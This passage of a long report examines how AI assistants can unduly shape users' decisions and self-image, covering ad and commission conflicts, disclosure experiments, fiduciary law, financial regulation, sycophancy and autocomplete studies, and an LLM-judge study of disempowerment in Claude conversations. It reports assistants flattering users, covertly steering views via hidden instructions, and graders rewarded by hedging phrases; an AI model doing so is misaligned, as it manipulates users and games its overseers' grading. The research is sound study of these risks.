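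Google shows ads in AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it would keep Claude free of ads.

Commissions create a more direct conflict than ads, because the provider earns money only if the user buys. OpenAI introduced purchases inside ChatGPT in September 2025 and charged merchants a fee for each sale. The company said the fee did not affect which products ChatGPT showed. But when several merchants sold the same product, ChatGPT ranked them partly by whether they let users buy it in the chat.

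Subscriptions bring the provider's interests closer to the user's, since the user is the one paying. But the provider still benefits from keeping users subscribed, and a user who has learned to decide without the assistant may cancel. Similarly, a company can sincerely avoid optimising for the time users spend with the assistant and still train it on their ratings, which may favour whatever brings people back.

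### When the answer itself is the advertisement

OpenAI's promise concerns ads shown beside the answer. A provider that put ads inside the answer would have much more influence, and users might not notice. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang and colleagues (2024) tested a chatbot that worked personalised product recommendations into its replies. The 179 participants had trouble detecting the ads and preferred the replies that contained hidden ads. Few used the disclosure that explained the advertising. Steering can also work on financial choices, as it did in the hidden-aim experiments.

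Ordinary variation in the answers would make such steering hard to catch. When Choukhmane and colleagues sent GPT-5.2 the same messages five times, the recommended proportion of shares typically varied by about 6.5 percentage points (the median standard deviation). If a provider shifted its recommendations by two or three points in a sponsor's favour, nobody could tell from one conversation. To detect the shift, an auditor would have to send the same questions hundreds of times, with and without the sponsor, and compare the averages.

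### Why disclosure may not help

The usual remedy for a conflict of interest is to tell the client about it. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this in 2005 by asking people to guess the value of coins in a jar. Each guesser saw the jar briefly from a distance and got advice from someone who had examined it closely. Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate, while others earned more if it was high. Only some of the guessers advised by the second group were told about that incentive.

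| Adviser's incentive | Average advice | Average guess |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accurate guess | About $16 | About $14 |
| High guess, not disclosed | About $20 | About $17 |
| High guess, disclosed | About $24 | About $18 |

Guessers discounted the advice more when they knew about the conflict, but not enough to make up for the advisers' greater exaggeration. Disclosure left the advisers better off and the guessers worse off. Cain and his colleagues suggested that advisers exaggerated partly to offset the expected discount and partly because they felt it was acceptable to mislead a client who had been warned. The guessers could not easily ignore a number once they had heard it, and had no way of knowing how much to subtract.

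Later experiments had more mixed results. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore again found in 2011 that disclosure had harmful effects, but Huseyn Ismayilov and Jan Potters reported in 2013 that it neither hurt nor helped. Sunita Sah and Loewenstein found in 2014 that when advisers could choose whether to accept a conflict of interest, many refused it if they had to disclose it. Disclosure may therefore work better by putting pressure on advisers than by warning clients.

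Sah, Loewenstein and Cain also found in 2013 that people sometimes felt more pressure to follow advice after the adviser admitted a conflict of interest, because refusing would imply that they thought the adviser was corrupt. The pressure eased when they could decide in private or change their minds later. Mara can do both with an assistant, and she need not worry about insulting it. An assistant also has no conscience for the disclosure to relieve. But if a company trained one to sell more labelled products, the training would favour whatever wording overcame people's suspicion of the label, which would reproduce the exaggeration without anyone intending it.

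A label would help Mara most if she could tell from it what to do next. "Sponsored" would show her only that someone paid, while "We earn £200 if you choose this fund; a similar one costs 0.1%" would also give her an alternative to compare.

### Fiduciary duties for AI companies

In 2014, the law professor Jack Balkin began arguing that some online companies should be "information fiduciaries". People give these companies sensitive information, much as they do with doctors and lawyers, and cannot see what happens to it. He proposed that the companies owe their users duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty when using this information.

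Lina Khan and David Pozen published the best-known objection to making online companies fiduciaries for their users in 2019. They argued that directors of a US company already owe duties to its shareholders, and cannot also be loyal to users if the company makes its money by holding users' attention and selling targeted ads. That business could survive only if the duty to users were too weak to protect them or to count as loyalty. Khan and Pozen also worried that the proposal would make dominant companies look trustworthy and draw attention away from competition law and direct limits on their business models.

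Balkin replied in 2020 that directors must pursue profit within the law, so a legal duty to users would limit what they could do for shareholders, just as environmental law does. He saw no reason why lawmakers could not also strengthen competition law. His reply deals well with the supposed clash of duties, but not with what loyalty would require, since lawmakers would still have to decide whether a loyal company may sell targeted ads at all.

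Marks thinks the original proposal failed because social media platforms were a poor fit. They do not act on the user's behalf for any defined purpose, users do not really delegate anything to them, and the relationship lacks the kind of trust that fiduciary law requires. Companies now market AI systems as advisers, therapists and companions, which encourages this trust. He would have courts look at how a company markets and designs its system, how the system presents itself and how people actually rely on it. Where a duty arises, loyalty would bar the company from taking kickbacks or exploiting users' emotional reliance, and the company could not use its terms of service to avoid the duty.

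This answers Khan and Pozen more clearly than Balkin's version did, at least for money advice. A company could sell ads for hot sauce beside a recipe and still be barred from taking commission on the funds it recommends. The harder cases involve users who trust an assistant in a role it never claimed. Mara's assistant, for example, was not marketed as a financial adviser. Marks places such cases at one end of a spectrum, where the duties may be weaker or absent.

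*Hopcraft* would be an obstacle in England, because the provider could argue that it never undertook to put Mara first. However, a car buyer knows that the dealer wants to sell a car, whereas OpenAI tells users that answers "are optimized based on what's most helpful to you". A court might treat such a statement as an undertaking of loyalty, though nobody has tested the argument. If it succeeded, a user could recover a hidden commission without proving that she had lost her independence, which a claim of undue influence would require.

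### What financial regulators do now

Financial advisers in Britain need authorisation to advise on buying or selling particular investments, but not to give general guidance, such as suggesting an emergency fund. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, holds that users of general-purpose AI are not receiving regulated advice. Fatchett (2026), in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, argues that this conclusion deserves serious scrutiny, while accepting that it involves legal complications. The FCA's position is harder to defend when an assistant tells a user with £40,000 to buy a named index fund than when it explains what an index fund is.

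The FCA may change its approach. In July 2026, a review by Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors, recommended that Britain examine whether models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini need regulating (Stanciuc, 2026, *A senior FCA official says Britain should weigh regulating AI models directly*). Lawyers said Mills wanted the FCA to consider an urgent review of which activities it regulates, but was not proposing an immediate crackdown on technology companies (International Adviser, *Industry welcomes proposed changes to regulatory perimeters in Mills Review*). By October, the FCA was urging AI providers to make the limits of their financial guidance clearer and had incorporated six of the review's recommendations into existing work (EconoTimes, *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits*). Stating these limits more clearly is a form of disclosure, so it may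 do little for someone who already trusts the assistant.

In the US, the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 covers people who are paid to advise others on securities. In *Lowe v SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court held that the Act did not cover the publisher of an investment newsletter, because he gave every subscriber the same impersonal advice. An assistant that bases its answers on a user's own savings and plans looks less like a newsletter. In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission proposed requiring brokers and investment advisers to eliminate or neutralise certain conflicts of interest created by predictive technology, instead of just disclosing them. The rule, which it withdrew in 2025, would have applied to firms it already supervised, not to general-purpose assistants as such.

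In Britain, if Mara's bank offered an assistant, the bank would have to meet the FCA's standards for treating customers, and she could complain to an ombudsman. If a fund manager advertised to her beside a ChatGPT answer, an authorised firm would normally have to issue or approve the ad. Oddly, on the FCA's current view, ChatGPT could recommend the same fund in the answer itself without any of these protections.

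## Advice about who one is

If Mara believes an assistant's description of her, that belief can change her. By contrast, if the assistant tells her that a fund charges 0.1% a year when it charges 0.6%, her belief doesn't lower the fee. In week eight the assistant described her as someone who puts other people's needs first. Suppose she then covers a colleague's shift because she thinks someone like her would, and she more easily remembers nursing her mother than forgetting her sister's birthday. Two months later the description fits her better than it did at first.

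Telling someone who she is can make the description true, to an extent that depends on the question. "Do I have ADHD?" is partly about the past, since a diagnosis requires symptoms that began in childhood. An assistant's answer can change what a woman remembers and tells a clinician, but not how she behaved as a child. The answer to "What are my values?" is less fixed, because someone who hears that she values independence may start choosing it, and regularly choosing something is a large part of valuing it. "Am I the sort of person who wants children?" is even harder to answer, because having a child may change what she wants.

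### Labels that change people

The philosopher Ian Hacking studied how classifications affect the people they describe. In *Making Up People*, an essay in the London Review of Books (2006), he calls these people "moving targets". Experts describe a kind of person, and those people change in response, so the description no longer quite fits. Hacking called this the looping effect.

One of Hacking's examples is multiple personality. A few psychiatrists began to diagnose it around 1970, and their early patients had two or three personalities. Within a decade the average was 17. Therapists had begun drawing out more of them as part of treatment. Psychiatrists also came to believe that childhood sexual abuse caused the condition, and patients then recovered memories of abuse. Hacking thought it pointless to argue about whether the condition was real. He said instead that multiple personality was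 not "a way to be a person" in 1955 but had become one by 1985.

Hacking's account of autism shows that a label can be accurate and still change people. He thought that high-functioning autistic people plainly existed in 1950, but that nobody then could have understood their own life in those terms. An assistant might be right that a user has ADHD, and its answer could still change how she explains a missed deadline or which jobs she applies for.

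The comparison with an assistant has limits. Multiple personality spread with the help of clinics, conferences and television talk shows, whereas Mara has only a phrase from a chat. Hacking also mentions the rival view that treatments, not ideas, change people. His evidence is historical, so it cannot show how much a label alone changes someone. Many people read in a horoscope that they are generous and behave as before, although an assistant's description is more personal.

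Mara's risk also differs slightly from the one Hacking emphasised. He described people who change until their descriptions no longer fit, but Laimann points out in *Capricious Kinds* that feedback can also stabilise a kind of person. If Mara grows into the assistant's description, she will probably take the fit as proof that it was right all along.

### Choices that change the chooser

Some choices change people far more than a label does. L. A. Paul (2015), in *What You Can’t Expect When You’re Expecting*, argues that people cannot rationally decide whether to have a child by imagining what it would be like. Having a first child is her main example of a transformative experience, which teaches a person something she could not have known without it and also changes her core preferences. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

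1. To choose rationally between outcomes, a person needs at least a rough idea of how much she would value each.
2. How much she would value having a child depends largely on what it would be like for her.
3. She cannot know what it would be like until she has one.
4. Having a child may also change the preferences by which she would judge the result.

If the premises hold, her present preferences cannot settle the matter. Paul applies the same reasoning to someone who decides against children because of how she imagines parenthood. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Transformative Experience*, ending a long relationship can also be transformative, especially for someone whose sense of identity centers on her partner. Mara may therefore already face such a choice.

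Many philosophers reject the third premise. Elizabeth Harman argues that someone who has helped to raise a much younger sibling has some evidence of what parenthood is like. Paul replies that parenthood might not be transformative for that person, because she has already had the relevant experience. This reply preserves the argument but limits it to people without such experience, and someone considering parenthood may not know whether her own experience is close enough. Amy Kind argues that imagination comes in degrees, so a person could start from babysitting and work up to imagining parenthood. That seems plausible for imagining lost sleep but less so for imagining a new sense.

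Others accept that people can't know what the experience would be like but deny that they need to know. Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa imagine a mystery box that it is reasonable to look into because everyone who does enjoys it, though nobody can describe what they saw. Similarly, someone considering gender transition may know little about life afterwards but know that her present life is unbearable. Paul answers that these people are not choosing based on what the outcome would be like, and that other people's valuations cannot make a choice authentically one's own. She may be right, but that makes her conclusion less alarming, since people can still choose sensibly on other grounds.

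Richard Pettigrew's reply concerns changing preferences. He suggests gathering evidence about how people's preferences change, then combining the values of a person's present and future selves. Suppose Mara now rates life with a child at 4 out of 10 and life without one at 6. Suppose also that 80% of similar women who have a child later rate that life at 9, and the other 20% rate it at 2. Her expected later rating is then:

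(0.8 × 9) + (0.2 × 2) = 7.6

Assuming Mara's rating of a childless life would stay at 6, having a child comes out ahead only if her later self gets more than about 56% of the weight. The figures are invented, but even with perfect statistics, Mara would still have to decide how much her present self should count. Paul also objects that the method treats a future self like another person and assumes that a 9 from a mother means the same as a 9 from her earlier self.

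### What a good adviser could do

An adviser can still help with such a choice. A good adviser would separate what Mara can find out, such as the cost of childcare or how often parents report regret, from what she can't. Sarah Moss's work suggests asking whether the statistics apply to Mara. If half of all mothers call childbirth miraculous but only a tenth of those who refuse an epidural do, a woman who plans to refuse one should not expect a 50% chance of finding it miraculous. The adviser could also suggest a partial trial, such as looking after a niece for a week.

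An assistant can summarise research and hundreds of parents' accounts in a minute. But in *Becoming a Vampire*, the opening chapter of her 2014 book, Paul points out that people who rely only on impersonal facts about how others respond leave their own perspective out of the decision. A friend with a two-year-old can offer something more personal, because Mara knew her before the child was born, can see how she has changed, and can visit on a bad afternoon.

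An adviser's loyalty is also hard to define here. Derek Parfit imagined a young Russian socialist who will one day inherit a fortune and wants to give it away. The young man tells his wife that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. An adviser loyal to him would help him commit to giving the money away, but the older man might call that a betrayal. An adviser who tells Mara "You'd be a wonderful mother" implicitly favours one possible future self over her present one and gives her a description to live up to. Paul suggests that people ask whether they want to discover who they would become. A human or AI adviser can ask Mara that question but can't find the answer in her messages.

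### Flattery and self-image

Experiments have found evidence that agreeable chatbots change how people see themselves. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026) describes the designs in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In one experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. The model validated some people's views on gun control and questioned others'. A third group discussed gun control with the model without special instructions, and a control group talked about cats and dogs. Another experiment, with 1,019 people, used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and healthcare.

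The validating chatbots made people more likely to consider themselves better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy, even though the main conversations were about politics and people had not asked for feedback on themselves. An assistant that praises someone's character directly might have a larger effect, but these experiments did not test that.

People's political views also changed slightly. *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the validating chatbot made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and 4.04 points more certain, while the questioning one made them 2.28 points less extreme. GPT-4o without special instructions did not significantly increase extremity. The remaining experiment, with 1,183 people, tested validation and facts separately. One-sided facts made attitudes more extreme, while validation mainly made the conversation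 more enjoyable. If self-descriptions work similarly, "You're so caring" may affect how Mara sees herself less than a list of five caring things she has done.

Such a list can mislead her even if every item is true. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) explains that when an assistant picks examples to fit a person's hypothesis, a rational person who assumes they come from the world at large will become more confident with each one but get no closer to the truth. Suppose Mara thinks it equally likely that she is or isn't unusually selfless. If each example were a random draw from her life and three times as likely for a selfless person, five of them would raise the probability that she is selfless to over 99%. But nearly everyone has done five selfless things, so if the assistant went looking for them, she learns almost nothing from the list.

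In the paper's experiment, people tried to work out the rule behind number sequences. Unmodified chatbots behaved much like chatbots told to supply confirming examples, and people who used the unmodified ones became about 5 points more confident. This seems to conflict with Rathje and colleagues' result for ordinary GPT-4o, but the tasks differed. Asking an assistant "Am I a people-pleaser?" is closer to the number task, because the person supplies a hypothesis and the assistant finds examples.

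Few users seem to worry about this. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined online discussions of ChatGPT and found that about 0.26% of users raised concerns about inflated self-importance or distorted self-perception. This figure is weak evidence of how common the problem is, because people whose self-image has become inflated are unlikely to complain about it. Participants in Rathje and colleagues' experiments considered the validating chatbots unbiased and the questioning ones highly biased.

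### Writing with an opinionated model

An assistant can also influence people by suggesting what they write. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others saw suggestions from GPT-3 whenever they paused for three quarters of a second, and could accept them word by word. Hidden instructions made the model argue to half of these writers that social media was good for society, and to the other half that it was bad.

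People who wrote with the model were about twice as likely as the control group to argue for the side it was slanted towards. They wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves and accepted only 11.5% whole from the model, so laziness was not the main reason. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who had used the model that favoured social media said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. These effects were small, about a fifth of a standard deviation in each direction. Few people noticed the slant; only 10% of those whose views matched it found the suggestions unbalanced, as did 30% of those who disagreed with it.

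The researchers had not asked for people's opinions beforehand, in case stating one made them stick to it. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes a follow-up by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues. In one of its two experiments, the researchers did record the views of 1,097 people, weeks in advance, then had them write about the death penalty, votes for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Views moved towards the model's side, except in the control group. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, made no difference. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said "Nothing helped" in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*.

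In the other experiment, with 1,485 people, attitudes to standardised testing moved by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. Suggestions that appeared while people wrote had more effect than a list of the same arguments shown beforehand, so something about writing with the model seems to matter. Self-perception theory may explain this. It holds that people with weak or unclear attitudes infer them from their own behaviour, so someone might read what she has written and conclude that she believes it. But views also shifted among the roughly 30% who accepted no suggestions, so this may not be the whole explanation.

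If the theory is right, it should also apply to self-descriptions. A person who lets an assistant finish the sentence "I have always been someone who..." in a dating profile or personal statement may come to believe what it wrote. Both studies were about public issues, though, so this is a guess.

### How long the effects last

Jakesch and colleagues measured opinions in the same session, and the follow-up also covered only the short term. The best evidence on duration comes from experiments in which a model tried to change people's political views. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) recontacted people five to ten months later and found that the effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9.

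Views about oneself might fade in the same way. But someone who has one conversation about immigration may not think about it again for weeks, whereas Mara's view of herself comes up whenever she makes a decision, and her assistant can remind her of it.

### One diary, two assistants

Suppose Mara uploads three months of her diary and asks what kind of person she is. One assistant tells her, "You are a natural caregiver who loses herself in other people." Another offers three readings. She may give way because she cares more about other people than about getting what she wants, or because she is afraid of what happens when she doesn't. Or she may give way less than she thinks, because she writes mostly after bad evenings. The assistant then asks her which entries fit each reading worst.

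The second assistant seems better because Mara has to compare the readings with what she remembers. Its approach also fits the view of Sharma and colleagues that values are something "each person must discover for themselves", so an assistant that substitutes its own value judgements risks disempowering the user even if the aim is to help. They found users who had sent messages drafted by Claude and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Mara might find it harder to notice that a description doesn't fit her, because after a few months she would be comparing it with a self-image that earlier descriptions had helped to form.

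An assistant's single verdict about who Mara is can still be useful if she treats it as a prompt to reflect. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng and colleagues cite research on coin tosses in which people's feelings about the result reflected what they already wanted. They also cite a study in which people used an AI system that made inferences about them and found that it helped them reflect, whether or not the inferences were right. If Mara reads "natural caregiver" and feels annoyed, she has learned something about what she wants. But an assistant, unlike a coin, can be tuned to please her, and she may like the description too much to question it.

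Offering Mara three readings can still mislead her, because all of them come from one diary and she may pick the most flattering. It can also be evasive. If the diary records that her partner stood in the doorway to stop her leaving, the assistant should say that her fear makes sense, rather than list that as one of three possibilities.

An experiment could show how much difference this makes. Researchers could collect diaries from people who keep them, write several plausible descriptions of each person, and give some people one description chosen at random and others all of them. A month later, they could ask the participants to describe themselves and ask their friends to describe them too. If people given a single description had moved towards it, receiving the description would have made it more accurate.

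### When a profile repeats an old description

An assistant with memory can reinforce its own description of a user without anyone else being involved. Suppose Mara repeats the assistant's phrase about putting others first, and the assistant stores it as a fact about her. When she later asks about a job, it recommends nursing because she puts others first, and it encourages her gift to the animal charity for the same reason. To Mara this looks like repeated confirmation, but it all comes from a single answer the assistant gave her one evening.

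A stored description can also become out of date. If Mara leaves her partner or has a child, her profile may still contain the preferences she had while she was deciding whether to. Old friends can have outdated ideas about her too, but they usually notice when someone has changed, and she can argue with them. She can correct a profile only if she looks at it and recognises that an entry is out of date, which is difficult if she has come to believe it. It would help if each entry showed its date and whether the user or the assistant said it first.

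An assistant's memory could also work against a fixed self-image. An assistant with a year of messages could point out that Mara called herself selfish in March and selfless in June, and ask what had changed. People rarely remember their earlier opinions of themselves accurately, so this reminder might be more useful to her than any description of who she is.

### Finding words for an experience

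Some people clearly benefit when an assistant gives them a description of themselves. People can only understand themselves through the concepts they have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of disabled people, who can easily find the concept of a "brave inspiration" but not that of a "thriving person in an unconventional body". A woman who has called herself lazy for twenty years may be greatly relieved to learn that adults can have ADHD, even before she knows whether she does. Hacking counts this relief among the moral benefits of biological explanations, because they free people from blame.

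Some people also have nobody safe to ask. A teenager who wonders whether he is gay may live with parents who would throw him out for it. Ibrahim and colleagues cite surveys in which many young people found it easier to discuss mental health with a chatbot than with a doctor or psychologist. Cheng and colleagues cite research suggesting that people recover better from bad experiences when they can make sense of them, and that writing about them improves well-being. An assistant that helps someone put an assault or a bereavement into words may bring some of the same benefits, although that research did not test conversations with AI.

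The danger is greater when the assistant's description is the only one a person hears. Hacking's last example of how people change classifications is resistance. Gay people took control of a category that doctors had treated as an illness, and some autistic people now say they do certain things better than everyone else and want to be left as they are. They did this together, by comparing their lives and arguing about what the words should mean. The teenager can do the same once he has a word to search for and other people to talk to.

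## Measuring how much judgment people hand over

Researchers cannot find undue influence just by looking for bad answers, because the same description can help one person understand her life and mislead another. When a task has a right answer, they can count how often people follow wrong advice. For example, if a doctor accepts an assistant's misreading of a scan, a later biopsy will show that the doctor relied on it too much. "Should I leave him?" has no known right answer to check against, so if Mara leaves after ten weeks of conversation, nobody can mark her decision as an error and trace it back to the assistant.

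Researchers could look at outcomes instead, such as whether Mara is happier a year later. But they cannot observe how that year would have gone if she had stayed, and a decision that someone else pushed her into may still turn out well. They could also look at the process, including whether she asked for a verdict or for help in reaching her own, and whether she talked to anyone else. A transcript shows some of this immediately, although people can ask for a verdict and then ignore it. Or researchers could ask her later whether the decision still seems like her own. This is close to Christman's test and has the same weakness if the assistant has changed the standards she judges by.

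Two large studies from 2026 mainly measure the process.

### Rating what a conversation could do

Sharma and colleagues describe three kinds of disempowerment, which concern beliefs, value judgments and actions. Their example is a man deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might wrongly convince him that the forest is degraded scrubland. It might give him accurate facts but pressure him to rank the local economy above wildlife. Or he might ask it to write his public comment because he is short of time, then submit one that does not reflect his view.

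A transcript rarely shows a person's real values, so the researchers rated "disempowerment potential", meaning how far a conversation could distort someone's beliefs, value judgments or actions, whether or not it did. They compare this to a visit to the doctor. The doctor controls the prescription and much of what the patient understands about her illness, so every visit has this potential, but it does no harm if the doctor acts in the patient's interest.

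An LLM judge, a language model prompted to classify conversations, rated each one as none, mild, moderate or severe for three kinds of disempowerment potential. It also rated four amplifying factors, which don't disempower anyone by themselves but may make disempowerment more likely. The last column shows how often each was rated severe, according to Anthropic. Two of the four researchers worked there.

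| Rating | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Severe cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reality distortion potential | Lets a minor error pass | Validates questionable beliefs | Confirms delusions or invents information | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion potential | User sometimes asks its opinion | User regularly treats it as the arbiter of right and wrong | User systematically hands over moral judgment | 1 in 2,100 |
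| Action distortion potential | User seeks input on minor decisions | User delegates some significant decisions | User delegates many decisions across areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |
| Authority projection | Treats it as an expert in one area | Ranks its judgment above their own | Submits to it completely | 1 in 3,900 |
| Attachment | Enjoys a pleasant routine | Uses it in place of a relationship | Cannot separate their identity from it | 1 in 1,200 |
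| Reliance and dependency | Feels uneasy without it | Has difficulty functioning without it | Cannot function without it | 1 in 2,500 |
| Vulnerability | Is under some stress | Is in acute distress or major upheaval | Is in crisis or danger | 1 in 300 |

Under these rules, "He is clearly a narcissist" in the reply Mara received in week four counts towards reality distortion, because it is a confident factual claim about someone else's mind. "You deserve better" counts towards value judgment distortion, because it is a claim about what is right. Merely agreeing with a value judgment the user has already made does not count. A single very confident answer about a big decision can be enough for a moderate rating, as when an assistant tells a student who wants to study art to obey their parents and choose engineering.

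### What the judge found in 1.5 million conversations

The sample consisted of 1,499,397 Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A smaller model first removed those with no obvious relevance, such as coding help, which left 110,233 for full rating. Severe reality distortion potential, the most common severe kind, appeared in 0.076% of the whole sample, or about 1 in 1,300 conversations. Mild cases of each kind were much more common, appearing in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations.

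These averages are a poor guide to conversations in which people ask for personal advice, because about 40% of the conversations involved software development, where fewer than 1% showed moderate or severe potential of any kind. The rate was about 8% for relationships and lifestyle, although the chart in Anthropic's summary shows about 9.5%. It was roughly 5% for health and wellness.

Since nobody was allowed to read the conversations, a model summarised the flagged ones and grouped similar summaries. Reality distortion usually came from excessive agreement, less often from false precision about things nobody could know, and rarely from outright invention. The most common subject was what another person was thinking or feeling. Where the risk was to the user's actions, the assistant had typically written complete scripts, some with instructions on how many hours to wait before sending a message.

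Users nearly always asked for these verdicts and scripts, and seldom argued with them. Anthropic concludes that people were giving up their judgment voluntarily and that Claude was going along with it. A search for pushy or threatening language would therefore miss most of the cases. The pattern resembles presumed undue influence in English law, which requires no pressure.

The percentages are rough estimates. To check the judge, one person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales. The judge matched 74% of those 350 ratings exactly and came within one level on 96%. The 96% figure is weak evidence of accuracy, because a judge that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe". The initial filter also dropped about 12% of the conversations that the full judge would have rated moderate or severe on some scale. The judge also wrongly flagged many users as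 submitting to Claude's authority when they had ordered Claude to call them "Master".

The judge rated each conversation separately, which is the biggest limitation for a case like Mara's. Her ten weeks might appear as forty conversations, most of them rated none or mild. If the judge saw only the savings question, its rating could not account for the month the assistant had spent discussing a separation with her.

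### Signs of harm, regret and approval

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the potential had turned into actual disempowerment, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message. They found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048% of all conversations and of actual action distortion in 0.018%. As a rough estimate, signs of actual distortion appeared in 10% of the about 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion potential, and in 2% of the about 13,200 with moderate or severe action distortion potential.

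Both shares are probably too low. A user who regrets a message is counted only if she returns to the same conversation and says so, and most people have no reason to. The researchers found no cases of actual value judgment distortion, but that may only be because people don't announce that their values have shifted. On the other hand, someone who regrets sending the assistant's draft might also have regretted sending her own.

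Regret is also a better sign of some harms than of others. People who had sent messages that did not sound like them often regretted it immediately. Most of those who had adopted false beliefs, including conspiracy theories, still believed them, and some had ended relationships or lost money as a result. A survey that measured only regret would count these people as satisfied.

User ratings have the same problem. The researchers examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential of any kind got a higher share of thumbs up than average. Ratings fell below average when the user appeared to have acted on the advice and regretted it, but this is partly circular, because the judge used expressions of regret as one of the signs. Users who had adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings.

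In the same feedback, the share of conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards personal topics cannot explain all of the increase. But the people who leave feedback may have changed. For example, as models make fewer basic mistakes, users have less reason to complain about them, so conversations of this kind make up a larger share of the feedback.

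If users like these conversations, training on their preferences might produce more of them. To test this, the researchers wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. They then used one of Anthropic's reward models, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, to pick the best answer from larger and larger batches. The share of disempowering answers among those picked barely changed as the batches grew, which suggests that the reward model neither favoured nor avoided them much. Training with it would therefore probably not make the problem much worse, but it would not fix it either.

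The model that graded these answers sometimes gave different grades to two answers with identical advice because one added a phrase like "but you know best". An assistant trained on such grades could learn to add the phrase without changing its advice.

### Why rare events are hard to count

Even a good detector makes many mistakes when it looks for something rare. Suppose that 0.05% of conversations involve serious undue influence, and that a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In a million conversations, it would catch 450 of the 500 real cases and raise 9,995 false alarms. The chance that a flagged conversation is a real case is then:

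(0.0005 × 0.9) / (0.0005 × 0.9 + 0.9995 × 0.01) ≈ 4%

If a company interrupted every flagged user, it would be wrong about 24 times out of 25. A researcher who only counted flags would report a rate of about 1%, which is 20 times too high.

The judge in the Claude study must raise far fewer false alarms than this, since it rated fewer than one conversation in a thousand as severe for reality distortion. But even a very small error rate would matter. With the same true rate of 0.05%, a false-alarm rate of only 0.03% would produce almost exactly the published figure, and about four in ten flags would be wrong. A check on 50 conversations cannot detect an error rate that low. Researchers would need human ratings of several hundred flagged conversations to find out how many were flagged correctly, and of a large sample of unflagged ones to find cases the judge missed.

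A rate per conversation also differs from a rate per person. Someone who has ten conversations a week has about 500 in a year. If each had an independent 0.076% chance of severe reality distortion potential, the chance of at least one in the year would be:

1 − (1 − 0.00076)^500 ≈ 32%

The share of regular users affected is probably less than a third, because the same few people are likely to account for many of the severe conversations. Among 1,000 regular users, there would be about 380 severe conversations a year. If chance alone spread them out, they would involve about 316 people. If each affected person had ten, they would involve only 38 people, or 3.8%, but those people would be in much more trouble than someone who had one severe conversation.

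Sharma and colleagues did not link conversations by user, so nobody outside Anthropic can say which picture is more accurate. The company says that studying users over time could help it respond to sustained patterns instead of single messages. This research would also require it to monitor more closely the people whose privacy matters most.

### Four ways of delegating

*LLMs as Oracles* measures only how people phrase their requests. Cheng and colleagues distinguish delegating judgment, where a person asks a model for an interpretation, verdict, decision or finished text, from asking for material to form one's own. They name four roles that people give a model when they delegate, each with an alternative. The table applies them to Mara.

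| Task | Delegating request | Alternative request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Understanding someone | Interpreter: "Why did he go quiet at dinner?" | Contextualizer: "What might explain it?" |
| Judging right and wrong | Evaluator: "Was I wrong to read his messages?" | Deliberator: "How might different people see this?" |
| Choosing what to do | Decision-maker: "Should I leave him?" | Strategist: "What are my options?" |
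| Writing | Ghost-writer: "Write him a message ending it" | Editor: "Make my draft kinder" |

An LLM judge sorted messages into these eight roles or a ninth category for everything else. Two experts independently sorted 219 of the same messages. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was 0.71 between the judge and one expert, 0.65 between the judge and the other, and about 0.67 between the two experts. The judge was therefore about as reliable as an expert, but the experts often disagreed with each other.

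The categories are broad. "Why do I keep procrastinating?" counts as delegation, although people often ask friends such questions without feeling bound by the reply. In two public collections of conversations, more than 90% of the questions about understanding people or judging behaviour counted as delegation, compared with about half of those about choices or writing. Part of that difference may come from ordinary English, where "Was I wrong?" is a much more natural question than "What considerations bear on whether I was wrong?" The measure shows what people asked for but, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge, not what they did with the answer.

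### Trends in public logs and private histories

The older of the two collections, WildChat, contains conversations with ChatGPT from February 2023 to May 2024. The researchers classified about 60,000 messages with some personal element. Over those 15 months, requests for interpretation and requests for evaluation each rose as a share of the personal questions, while requests for possible strategies fell. When the researchers compared these requests with all the classified messages, only the rise in interpretation remained statistically clear. The newer collection, ThoughtTrace, dates from 2026 and has no trend to report. In that collection, men, people under 34 and frequent users delegated more.

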